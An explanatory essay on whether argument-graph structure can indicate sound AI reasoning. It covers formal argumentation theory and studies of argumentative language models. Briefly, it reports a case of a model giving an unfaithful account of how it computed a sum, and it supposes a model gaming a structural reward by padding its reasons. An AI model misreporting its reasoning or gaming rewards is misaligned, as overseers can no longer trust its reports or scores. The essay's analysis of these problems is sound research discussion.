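# Can the structure of an argument graph show whether an AI's reasoning is sound?

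## What an argument graph is and what it could tell us

An argument graph is a diagram of a piece of reasoning. Each statement is a point, called a node, and each line between nodes, called an edge, shows that one statement supports, attacks or depends on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, Richard Whately saw a use for such diagrams in his 1826 logic textbook, and John Henry Wigmore drew charts of courtroom evidence in 1913.

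Much of the reasoning that researchers now turn into graphs comes from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models write step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A trace can run to hundreds of steps, and nobody can read all of this text. But a program can count a graph's nodes and edges instantly, so it would be very useful if the graph's shape correlated with the quality of the reasoning.

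### A small example

Take an argument about a road bridge:

- C (the claim): The bridge can carry a ten-tonne truck.
- R1 (supports C): An engineer passed the bridge in March.
- R2 (supports C): Trucks of that weight crossed it all last year without trouble.
- O (attacks C): A flood in April washed gravel from under one of the piers.

This graph has four nodes and three edges. Its depth, the number of edges on the longest path to the claim, is one. If someone backs up R1 by adding that the engineer's signed report is on file, the depth becomes two. Branching is the number of edges that meet at a node, which is three at C. A cycle is a path that follows the arrows and returns to its starting node. Suppose someone defends R1 by saying that the engineer is reliable, and defends her reliability by saying that she passed this bridge and the bridge is fine. C then supports the statement that she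 is reliable, which supports R1, which supports C.

A cycle in an argument graph can be a sign of circular reasoning. Circular arguments are formally valid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) points out, because p follows from p, but they give no independent reason to believe p. In the graph of a reasoning trace, though, a cycle may only record that the model went back to check something. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, merged steps that repeat the same content into one node, which can create cycles even when the steps in the original text are in sequence.

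Premises can also combine in different ways. R1 and R2 are convergent, meaning that each gives C some support alone. Linked premises support a conclusion only together. For example, "The murderer was very strong" clears George only if we add that George is not very strong. Only some diagrams mark this difference, and the number of edges can depend on it.

Depth, branching and the number of cycles are structural features, so a program can compute them without reading the statements. This makes them attractive, but it also limits what they can show. If we changed O to "A flood in April wetted the handrail", every structural feature would stay the same, although the objection would now be worthless.

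### Three graphs for one answer

An elicited graph is one that a model writes when a user asks it to set out its argument as nodes and edges, perhaps after the model has already settled on an answer. An extracted graph is one that a program or another model draws afterwards from the reasoning trace. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, for example, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet redraw the traces of ten models as graphs. Researchers can also draw graphs of parts of the computation inside a model, which involves billions of operations for each word. Philosophers make a similar division when they treat an argument as something in a mind, something that people communicate, or an abstract object.

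Extracting an argument from ordinary prose requires interpretation, because the extractor has to drop digressions, reword rhetorical questions and supply unstated premises. When several premises would fit, logicians often follow a principle of charity and choose the one that makes the argument most credible. Two careful readers can therefore get different graphs from the same text, and a generous extractor could make a trace full of gaps look complete.

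The internal computation can differ from both. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its exact last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. As a graph, that explanation is a single chain of steps, while the computation has parallel branches that merge. Measuring depth or branching from the explanation would therefore give the wrong figures for the computation, even though the answer is right and the school method works. However, Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model.

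A graph can also represent the text closely without showing how much each step mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had models resume their reasoning 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often they reached the original final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps raised the possibility of an error in nearly the same words. The earlier step did not change the chance of reaching the original answer, which was correct. The later one uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. An extracted graph might well show both steps as the same kind of node. Language models given only the text identified influential steps better than chance, but even the best performed far below the limit set by noise in the measurements.

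### Valid, sound, correct, faithful

People who call a piece of reasoning "good" may have any of four properties in mind. A deductive argument is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with an argument that all toasters are time-travel devices, because all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device. This argument is valid but not sound, because its premises are false. The entry also gives an invalid argument, which concludes that John Paul II is a pope because all popes reside at the Vatican and he resides there. The conclusion was true in his lifetime, but the premises don't guarantee it, since the same reasoning would also lead to the conclusion that any Swiss Guard who lives there is a pope.

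The shape of an argument graph cannot settle whether an argument is valid unless somebody has already judged each step and labelled the edges accordingly. Most logicians hold that validity depends on form alone, but logical form includes words such as "all", "no" and "some", which an argument graph leaves inside the nodes. The toaster argument and the pope argument both have a graph with two linked premises and a conclusion, yet only one of them is valid. The shape also has no bearing on whether the premises are true. At best, it can be a statistical sign of good reasoning.

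The bridge argument is non-deductive, meaning that its reasons make the claim more likely without guaranteeing it. Much of what people and AI systems argue is also non-deductive. For such arguments, informal logicians use a looser counterpart of soundness, which requires that the premises be true, or at least acceptable, and that they give the conclusion enough support.

Correctness is a property of the final answer alone. Experiments on AI mostly measure correctness, because it is easy to check against an answer key, and use it as an imperfect stand-in for soundness. Banfi and colleagues found traces in which a model reached the right answer after starting down a wrong path and recovering near the end, and others in which it eliminated multiple-choice options in a way that came close to guessing.

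Written reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of paths. When reasoning is faithful, whatever in the prompt bears on the answer reaches it through the written reasoning. If a shortcut runs straight from the prompt to the answer instead, the written reasoning may be a rationalization. One test is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

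None of these properties guarantees the others. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 describes a sound way to reach the correct answer, but the account is unfaithful. A model could also write down mistaken reasoning, follow it exactly and get the answer wrong, and its trace would then be faithful but unsound.

### Testing a feature as a predictor

Suppose researchers have 1,000 traces and know which ones ended in a right answer. They compute a structural feature for each trace, fit a rule on some of the traces, and measure the share of the rest that the rule guesses correctly. That share is the rule's accuracy, which means little on its own. If 70% of the answers are right, a rule that always guesses "right" scores 70%, so a feature is useful only if its rule beats this base rate.

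A graph also has to improve on a length baseline, which predicts correctness using only the length of the trace. For most of the models that Feng and colleagues studied, shorter traces were more often right than longer ones on the same question. Longer traces also tend to have more nodes, and with them more depth and more branches, so a graph feature can easily predict correctness only because it reflects length. For one model in the study by Banfi and colleagues, length alone predicted with 65.9% accuracy whether the answer to a graduate-level science question was right.

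Other studies report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relation. With thousands of traces, even a tiny correlation can be statistically significant, so its size matters more than its significance.

The most serious trap, in my invented figures as in real data, is the difficulty of the questions.

 

Suppose that a model answers one easy question and one hard question, 100 times each. On the hard question it explores more branches and makes more mistakes, but within each question the branching makes no difference:

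| | Few branches | Many branches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy question | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 18 of 20 right (90%) |
| Hard question | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 24 of 80 right (30%) |
| Both together | 78 of 100 right (78%) | 42 of 100 right (42%) |

Across all 200 traces, 42% of those with heavy branching are correct, compared with 78% of the rest, a correlation of about −0.37. Within each question, heavy branching and correctness are not correlated.

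Comparing averages makes this problem worse. On the easy question, 20% of the traces have many branches and 90% of the answers are right; on the hard one, the figures are 80% and 30%. If we add a question of medium difficulty, with figures of 50% and 60%, the three pairs of averages lie on a straight line. The correlation between average branching and average accuracy is then −1, even though branching cannot separate right traces from wrong ones on any of the three questions. Comparing average scores across whole benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) has the same weakness, and benchmarks also differ in subject and answer format.

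Comparing traces on the same question solves this problem. Feng and colleagues collected 16 traces per question from each model. They subtracted the question's average from each trace's feature value and from its correctness, then correlated what was left. Questions that a model always got right or always got wrong dropped out because they can't show whether the feature varies with correctness. Applying this procedure to the table gives a correlation of zero. Two traces on the same question can still differ in both length and shape, so researchers also need the length baseline.

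### When the feature becomes a target

A feature that predicts correctness can help choose between answers. In best-of-n selection, a model produces n answers to a question and a score decides which one to keep. Picking at random sets the floor, and picking a correct answer whenever there is one sets the ceiling. When Banfi and colleagues drew five answers per question from one model on a broad knowledge test, the floor was 43.2% and the ceiling was 68.3%, so a score could have raised accuracy by at most about 25 percentage points. The candidates all answer the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain any improvement.

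Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes many answers, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the answers that earned high rewards. For mathematics problems, the reward is often 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers can also base the reward on anything else they can compute, including a structural feature of the argument graph.

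That invites gaming, which means raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the reward counts supporting reasons, a model can raise its score by splitting R1 into three: an engineer came in March, she looked at the bridge, and she passed it. Together, the three give no more evidence that the truck is safe than R1 did.

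Features that predict correctness only through question difficulty are especially poor training targets. In the table, training could teach the model to write few branches every time. All 200 traces would then resemble the group that was 78% right, but still only 120 would be right. A feature that still predicts correctness among traces for the same question is a better candidate, but that evidence comes from traces the model wrote before anyone rewarded the feature.

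## Formal argumentation: what acceptance in a graph means

AI researchers drew argument graphs long before language models existed. In the early 1980s, some wanted programs that could follow a dispute between people. Such a program had to work out which earlier statements each new remark supported or attacked. In *Argument Molecules*, Birnbaum (1982) represented the whole dispute as an argument graph and asked whether such graphs have useful structural properties, "abstracted from the specific propositions they relate".

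The most influential answer came from Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist in Bangkok. His paper *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) dropped the support links, kept the attacks, and set out to formalize the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best".

### Dung's framework

An argumentation framework in Dung's sense has two parts, a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Whatever premises an argument has, the theory ignores them, and only its attacks on other arguments and theirs on it matter. Suppose that the dispute about the bridge goes like this:

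- a: The bridge can carry the truck, because an engineer passed it in March.
- b: The March inspection is out of date, because a flood in April washed gravel from under a pier.
- c: The flood no longer matters, because a crew replaced the gravel in May.

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. To work out which arguments a reasonable person could accept together, we need a few definitions:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
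- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- An admissible set is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.
- The grounded extension is the smallest conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. In a finite graph, we can build it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding those they defend, and repeating until nothing new comes in.

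For the bridge, the candidate sets come out as follows:

| Set | Conflict-free? | Admissible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a} | Yes | No, because nothing in it attacks b |
| {b} | Yes | No, because nothing in it attacks c |
| {c} | Yes | Yes, because c has no attackers |
| {a, c} | Yes | Yes, because c attacks b |
| {a, b}, {b, c} or {a, b, c} | No | No |

The empty set is also admissible, since it has no members to defend. The largest admissible set is {a, c}, so it is the only preferred extension. It is also stable, because b is the only argument outside it and c attacks b. To find the grounded extension, we start with c, which nothing attacks. We then add a, because c defends it, and nothing is left to add. All three methods give {a, c}, so the claim about the bridge is accepted.

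The methods can give different results when arguments attack each other. In a standard example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not, because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other, so each alone forms a preferred extension that is also stable. The grounded extension is empty, which suits a cautious reasoner who would accept neither argument. A graph can also have no stable extension. If its only argument attacks itself, the only conflict-free set is empty, and the empty set attacks nothing. Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be empty.

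An argument is in one of these sets if it survives the attacks that somebody has put into the graph. We could replace the text of c with nonsense, and a would still be in the grounded extension as long as the arrow from c to b remained. An argument that nobody has attacked is included automatically. If a graph contained only the argument that the Earth is flat because the horizon looks flat, that argument would be in every preferred, stable and grounded extension.

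Dung wrote that nobody could formally prove his theory correct, and that the way to support it was with convincing examples. He showed that several existing logics for reasoning with incomplete information are special cases of it, and that it reproduces known solutions to problems in game theory. These results are good evidence that his definitions capture how a debate works, but they don't show how often the surviving conclusions are true. Even as an account of debate, the rule that unattacked arguments are automatically accepted is open to dispute. Yun, a computer scientist in Lyon, works with a version in which an agent may rationally reject an argument out of doubt, without having a counterargument.

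Repetition has no effect in Dung's framework, because acceptance doesn't depend on how many arguments each side has. If someone repeats b, and c attacks the copy too, a is still accepted. But if a new argument d attacks c and goes unanswered, the grounded extension becomes {b, d}, which leaves out a. Someone can therefore defeat the claim about the bridge by making one more objection after their opponent has stopped replying.

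### Adding support and strength

Most arguments include reasons for a claim as well as objections to it, so a bipolar argumentation framework has support links as well as attacks. Some reasons are better than others, so a quantitative bipolar framework also gives each argument a base score, usually between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its supporters and attackers are taken into account. Thieyre (2026) notes that debates on Kialo, a website where users post points for and against a claim, have almost exactly this form.

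These frameworks grew partly out of tools for design decisions, in which the options were nodes with their pros and cons beneath them. People supplied the base scores, which *Comparing and integrating argumentation-based with matrix-based decision support* describes as a measure of importance according to domain experts. More recently, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had language models write the arguments and assign the base scores.

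A program then has to combine the numbers. One widely used method is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues designed in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016) to replace an earlier method whose results could jump abruptly. DF-QuAD starts with the arguments that have no supporters or attackers, whose final strength is their base score, and works towards the claim. It handles each argument in two steps.

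The first step pools the supporters into one number and the attackers into another. If the supporters have strengths v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, their pooled strength is

vₛ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

or 0 if there are none. The same formula gives vₐ, the pooled strength of the attackers.

The second step moves the argument's base score, v₀, up or down according to which side is stronger:

- If vₛ is larger than vₐ, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ).
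- If vₐ is larger than vₛ, the final strength is v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ).
- If they are equal, the final strength is v₀.

The result always stays between 0 and 1, because the distance moved is a fraction of the room that remains in that direction.

For example, a claim might have a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.6. With only one argument on each side, pooling leaves the strengths unchanged, so vₛ = 0.8 and vₐ = 0.6. The final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. This is slightly above the base score, as we would expect when the supporter is slightly stronger than the attacker.

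Adding a copy of the supporter raises the pooled support to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and the claim's strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.6) = 0.68. The claim is stronger even though the copy contains nothing new. Each further copy adds less, and in this example the strength can never exceed 0.7.

When the supporter is weaker, copying it can reverse the verdict. If its strength is only 0.3 and the attacker's is still 0.6, the claim ends up at 0.35. With two copies of the supporter, the claim reaches about 0.46, and with three, about 0.53. Freedman and colleagues treat a claim as true when its strength is above 0.5, so under their rule, repeating this weak reason three times would be enough to make the claim count as true.

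This happens because the pooling formula is the same one that gives the probability that at least one of several independent events will occur. It rightly gives more weight to two witnesses who saw an accident from different corners than to one, but it gives the same extra weight to one witness whose statement appears twice. Other methods share the problem. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, compare DF-QuAD with an older method called gradual valuation, which adds up the contributions of supporters with no ceiling on the total. On that method's scale from −1 to 1, a claim with one plain supporter and no attackers gets 0.33, and a second copy of the supporter raises it to 0.5.

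A program could easily delete exact copies. It would have much more trouble with "An engineer passed the bridge in March" and "The bridge got through its spring inspection", which may well report the same event. To find out, someone has to read them and perhaps look up the inspection records.

### Two arguments with the same graph

DF-QuAD is only partly structural, since its base scores can reflect a judgement about what each argument says. Giving every argument the same base score removes that judgement. Rago and colleagues do this in their adapted version, which gives the same results as setting every base score to 0.5.

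In the original bridge graph, two reasons support the claim and the flood attacks it. With every base score at 0.5, the pooled support is 0.75, the attack is 0.5 and the claim gets 0.625. The claim gets the same score if the objection is changed to say that the flood only wetted the handrail. A person who read the new objection would give it a base score near 0, and the claim would then rise to about 0.875, but that improvement would come entirely from the reader's judgment.

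The problem is general, and does not depend on the details of DF-QuAD. Any two arguments with the same graph must receive the same purely structural score. But a sound argument and an unsound one can have the same graph. For example:

- All whales are mammals, and all mammals have lungs, so all whales have lungs.
- All whales are fish, and all fish have gills, so all whales have gills.

Both arguments are valid, and both have two linked premises and a conclusion, but only the first is sound, because whales aren't fish. No score based only on structure can distinguish them. Every graph that fits a sound argument also fits an unsound one, because we can replace a true premise with a false statement and keep every arrow.

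A graph's shape can still be statistical evidence of soundness, even if some graphs with that shape represent unsound reasoning. Writers who reason well may also tend to produce graphs of a certain shape, but this tendency depends on the writer and can differ between writers.

Suppose that half of one writer's arguments are sound, and that 60% of the sound ones have deep graphs, compared with 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 arguments, 300 sound ones and 100 unsound ones are deep, so an argument with a deep graph has a 75% chance of being sound. A second writer is also right half the time, but has noticed that readers like depth and makes 90% of all arguments deep, sound or not. A deep graph from this writer leaves the chance at 50%. A third writer uses depth as the first does, but only 10% of this writer's arguments are sound. Out of 1,000, 60 sound arguments and 180 unsound ones are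 deep, so a deep graph raises the chance of soundness from 10% to only 25%. How likely an argument with a given graph is to be sound therefore depends on who wrote it. Further training can change both how often a language model's arguments are sound and how often their graphs are deep, so a retrained model should count as a new writer.

Researchers sometimes use a purely structural score as a standard of comparison. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the text of debates, including a jury's deliberations from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, and asked them to rank the arguments. They compared these rankings with one that QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, computed from graphs the models were not given. The datasets had no base scores, so every argument started at 0.5. On one set of debates, the average correlation between the two rankings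 was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples.

The researchers chose QuAD partly because earlier work had found that its principles agree closely with people's judgements of argument strength. That makes it a reasonable way to check whether a model can follow who is answering whom. But the reference ranking would not place a debater's best point any lower if it rested on an invented fact, so a model that spotted the invention and ranked the point lower would score worse.

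### Building attacks from premises and rules

One reply is that these graphs are too coarse, and should show the premises and logic inside each node. Researchers in structured argumentation spell out both, and derive the attacks from them instead of letting someone draw an attack wherever they like.

In ASPIC+, one of the main systems of this kind, the user supplies a set of premises and two sorts of rules. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion whenever its premises hold. A defeasible rule only gives a presumption in favour of its conclusion, as in "witnesses usually tell the truth". Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, explain the resulting attacks with a story about a man called John. We believe that John was in Holland Park one morning, and Holland Park is in London, so it follows strictly that he was in London. There are three ways to attack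 an argument in this system:

- Undermining is an attack on an uncertain premise. Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam that morning, which gives us a reason to doubt that John was in Holland Park.
- Rebutting is an attack on the conclusion of a defeasible rule. If we believe that John was in the park because we think we saw him there, Jan's statement attacks a conclusion that we drew from our eyesight.
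- Undercutting is an attack on the defeasible step itself. Jan is a friend of John's, and John is a suspect in a robbery in the park, so the rule about witnesses may not apply to Jan.

Nobody can attack the strict step from Holland Park to London. The user can rank arguments by strength, and an undermining or rebutting attack then fails if its target is stronger than the attacker. An undercutting attack succeeds regardless of the ranking. The program works out which attacks succeed, then applies Dung's definitions to the resulting graph.

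Assumption-based argumentation achieves something similar with fewer components. It defines arguments and attacks in terms of rules, assumptions and their contraries (Čyras, Fan and colleagues, *Assumption-Based Argumentation*). One assumption might be that Jan is honest, with "Jan has a reason to lie" as its contrary. An argument that derives the contrary attacks every argument that relies on the assumption. Researchers have mostly used this approach to sort arguments into acceptable and unacceptable sets, but *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) begins to add graded strengths to it.

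Building the attacks this way lets us check whether the surviving conclusions make sense together, and in several early systems they did not. *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (Caminada and Amgoud, 2007) gives an example about another John. He wears what looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married, but he also often stays out late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Under two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not.

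In an early version of ASPIC+, the argument that John has a wife and the argument that he has none attacked each other. Nothing attacked the arguments that he is married and that he is a bachelor, so both were in the grounded extension. Dung's definitions worked properly on this graph, but the graph lacked the conflict between being married and being a bachelor, which any reader would have seen. This omission can't be detected from the graph's shape, because a sensible debate could also produce four unattacked arguments and two that attack each other.

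Caminada and Amgoud proposed three requirements, which they called rationality postulates:

- Closure: if the conclusions include everything a strict rule needs, they also include what follows from it.
- Direct consistency: the conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction appears even after someone applies all the strict rules to the conclusions.

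The example satisfies direct consistency, since "married" and "bachelor" are not literally a statement and its negation, but it violates the other two conditions. The system concludes that John is married but not that he has a wife, and taking the next step by hand leads to a contradiction. Caminada and Amgoud found that a system by Donald Nute failed on the same example, and that two other published systems handled it correctly but failed on slightly more complicated ones.

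Their repair adds the reversed form of each strict rule. For example, the rule that married men have wives gives the rule that a man without a wife is not married. The evidence that John is married then yields an argument that he is not a bachelor, and vice versa. Under the grounded extension, the only conclusions left are that he wears the ring and stays out late. For preferred extensions, the repair also requires that arguments rebut only conclusions that came from defeasible rules.

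Modgil and Prakken report a general result for ASPIC+ that covers these three postulates and a fourth, which says that whenever an argument is in an extension, all the smaller arguments inside it are too. The system satisfies all four if the strict rules come with their reversed forms or an equivalent, the premises marked as certain don't contradict each other, and the ranking of arguments meets some mild conditions.

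These guarantees bear on soundness because if a set of conclusions is inconsistent, at least one of them is false, so any reasoning that leads to all of them has gone wrong somewhere. But consistency is only a minimum requirement. The conclusion that all toasters are time-travel devices contradicts nothing else in its graph. If a user entered its two premises as certain and its inference as strict, ASPIC+ would allow no attacks on it. The theorem requires the certain premises to be compatible with one another but not to be true, so the user has to check their truth.

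The user also chooses the defeasible rules and ranks the arguments, and the right choices can depend on the subject matter. Modgil and Prakken show this with two examples that have the same pattern of premises and rules, with the same order of priority among them. In one, a man snores in a library, snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may exclude people who misbehave. But he is also a professor, and the library may not exclude professors. In the other, a woman was born in Scotland, so she is presumably Scottish, and Scots presumably like whisky. But she is a fitness lover, and fitness lovers presumably don't like whisky.

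ASPIC+ can rank competing arguments by comparing the last defeasible rule in each or the weakest element anywhere in each. Comparing the last rules excludes the professor and concludes that the woman likes whisky, while comparing the weakest elements gives the opposite result in both cases. According to Modgil and Prakken, some people have argued that comparing the last rules works better for the library, since the real conflict is between two rules about access. For the whisky, they find it more reasonable to let the doubt about whether she is Scottish weaken the whole chain. So even a graph that spells out every premise, rule and priority may not settle which argument should win, because someone still has to recognize whether the dispute is about what a library may do or what a person is like.

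When a program builds the graph from ordinary text, the links can also be wrong. *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) applies a version of assumption-based argumentation to risk assessments written by AI agents. A classifier labels each pair of statements as support, attack or neither. On a standard collection of short argumentative texts, it scored 0.79 out of 1 on F1, which penalises both missed and mistaken labels. To catch false claims, the user supplies a file of facts. The program adds these as nodes that can attack the agents' statements but cannot be attacked by them. This can expose an invented claim that is consistent with the agents' other statements, if the file covers the subject and the classifier recognises the conflict. If the file contains an error, a true statement can drop out of the accepted set, and the remaining statements will still be consistent.

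## Verifying claims with graphs that a model writes

Freedman and colleagues developed argumentative large language models (ArgLLMs), in which a model writes and scores the arguments and DF-QuAD computes the result. They tested ArgLLMs on claim verification, which means deciding whether a statement such as "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain" is true.

### How an ArgLLM reaches a verdict

The procedure has four steps:

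1. A program asks the model for one short argument that supports the claim and one that attacks it. The model can reply "N/A" if it has no convincing argument to offer.
2. For a deeper tree, the program asks for a supporter and an attacker of each of those arguments. Counting the claim, a tree of depth one has three nodes and a tree of depth two has seven.
3. The program shows the model each argument again and asks how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case. The prompt tells the model to consider whether the argument is true as well as how well it supports or refutes its target. The reply becomes the base score.
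4. DF-QuAD combines the scores, and the claim counts as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

The claim needs a base score too. Freedman and colleagues tried both a neutral 0.5 and the model's own confidence in the claim. For the Kepler claim, the model scored the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. Starting from 0.5, the claim's final score would be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575. The published score is 0.75, which the formula gives if the claim starts at about 0.7. If it did start there, the two arguments together raised the score by only about 0.05.

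The researchers tested seven models, including Mixtral, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim calls for several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. For comparison, they also asked each model for a direct answer, for its confidence in the claim, and for an answer after chain-of-thought reasoning. Averaged over the seven models, the accuracies in percent were:

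| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 72 | 66 | 60 |
| Confidence in the claim | 72 | 65 | 59 |
| Chain of thought | 74 | 68 | 62 |
| Tree of depth 1, claim starts at 0.5 | 67 | 60 | 55 |
| Tree of depth 2, claim starts at 0.5 | 67 | 61 | 56 |
| Tree of depth 1, model scores the claim | 74 | 66 | 58 |
| Tree of depth 2, model scores the claim | 73 | 65 | 58 |

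Trees that start from the model's own confidence in the claim do about as well as direct answers and slightly worse than chain of thought. The best comparison for these trees is with that confidence alone, which gives the right verdict 65.7% of the time across the three datasets. Adding a tree of depth one raises this to 66.0%. When the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, so that the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy drops to 60.4%. Accuracy also drops with the larger GPT-4o, tested only on MedClaim, from 85% with direct answers to 74% with a neutral tree of depth one.

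These models are now old, but a newer one had the same problem. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 2,186 questions about how debates turned out, such as whether a petitioner won in the US Supreme Court. It got 74.4% right when it answered directly and 75.6% with chain of thought. With neutral ArgLLM trees, it got 65.7% right at depth one and 64.6% at depth two. Predicting who won a debate is different from judging who was right, so this result is weaker evidence about soundness than the results on factual claims.

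### Shape or scores?

The shape of an ArgLLM's tree is almost no help in judging whether a claim is true, because it is nearly always the same. The model writes one supporting and one attacking argument for every claim, unless it omits one. If we gave every node a base score of 0.5, support and attack would cancel throughout the tree, and every claim would end at exactly 0.5, whether true or false. When the tree has depth one and the claim has a base score of 0.5, the method just checks which of the two arguments the model scored higher.

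Adding a second level made little difference. Averaged over the models and datasets, it raised accuracy by about one point when the claim started at 0.5 and lowered accuracy by about half a point when the model scored the claim.

Changing the source of the scores can matter far more. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) kept the same tree shapes and compared four ways of producing base scores. One asks the model for its confidence, as before. Another, called eccentricity, has the model write ten versions of a text and measures how much they differ in meaning. With GPT-4o mini and neutral trees of depth one, accuracy on TruthfulClaim was 74.8% with stated confidence and 51.2% with eccentricity, barely better than chance. When the model also scored the claim, the eccentricity trees reached 72.2%, so a good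 score for the claim made up for nearly useless scores elsewhere in the tree.

A graph's shape can carry some information if the model chooses how many arguments to write. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-8B write any number of supporters and attackers, and allowed the verdicts true, false and uncertain. In one condition they set every base score to 0.5, so that only the number of arguments on each side mattered. Under their thresholds, a claim then counts as true if it has supporters and no attackers, or one attacker and at least three supporters. It counts as false if those numbers are reversed, and as uncertain otherwise.

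This counting rule was right on 55.5% of 750 claims, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Base scores from the same model raised accuracy to 58.5%, and scores from a model trained for the purpose raised it to 67.7%. Direct answers got 63.5%. So the count does predict correctness, but it probably reflects which side the model already leaned towards, since a model can produce more arguments for that side. The dataset may also have helped, because all the uncertain claims came from a collection of debate topics, on which it is easy to find arguments for both sides. On 1,746 real-world claims, with accuracy averaged over the three verdicts, counting got 40.5% and the model's own base scores got 40.6%.

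The same researchers also trained the model that wrote the arguments, rewarding it whenever the graph gave the right verdict. With the original scorer, this training raised accuracy by less than one point on the 750 claims and by two points on the real-world claims.

ArgRAG, another nearly structural system, did worse. It turns each passage that a search returns into a node, has a model label which passages support or contradict the claim and each other, and gives every node a base score of 0.5. When Han and colleagues tested it with five passages per claim, it was right on 68.7%, 63.5% and 81.0% of the claims in three datasets. The same language model was right on 78.6%, 68.0% and 84.0% when it answered directly without any passages.

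None of these studies shuffled the links between arguments while keeping every argument and its base score the same. If accuracy stayed the same in that test, the links would be contributing nothing. Han and colleagues came closest on the debate questions, when they gave a model the same arguments with and without the graph. At depth two, the model was right 75.1% of the time with the graph and 73.9% without it, but at depth one it did slightly better without the graph. The version with the graph also included the scores, so the small gain at depth two may not come from the links.

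Han and colleagues got better results with their own system, which writes arguments from each speaker's viewpoint in a debate. It scored 78.4%, but its claim started from the answer of a separate model that scored 77.0% alone. With a neutral start, the system scored 74.8%. On questions where the separate model was at least 80% confident, the system's arguments corrected 25 of that model's errors and introduced 33 new ones.

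### Merging trees from several models

An ArgLLM scores its own arguments, so a model with a false belief can write a bad argument and then give it a high score. Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, separated the two jobs. Three small open models each wrote up to three arguments about a claim, a program attached them all to a single tree, and GPT-4o mini scored them. To isolate the effect of merging, the researchers also computed a verdict from each model's tree separately and took a majority vote. These are the accuracies at depth one, in percent:

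| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote of three trees, claim starts at 0.5 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 56.8 |
| Merged tree, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| Vote of three trees, GPT-4o mini scores the claim | 82.3 | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| Merged tree, GPT-4o mini scores the claim | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |

Merging trees raised accuracy by 1 to 3.5 points, though these figures are slightly inflated because they use the better of two merging methods. Having GPT-4o mini score the claim added 13.3 points on average, while adding a second level of arguments raised or lowered accuracy by only about one point. The merged tree was more accurate than GPT-4o mini alone on misconceptions, about as accurate on StrategyClaim, and less accurate on medicine, where the small models probably had little useful knowledge to add.

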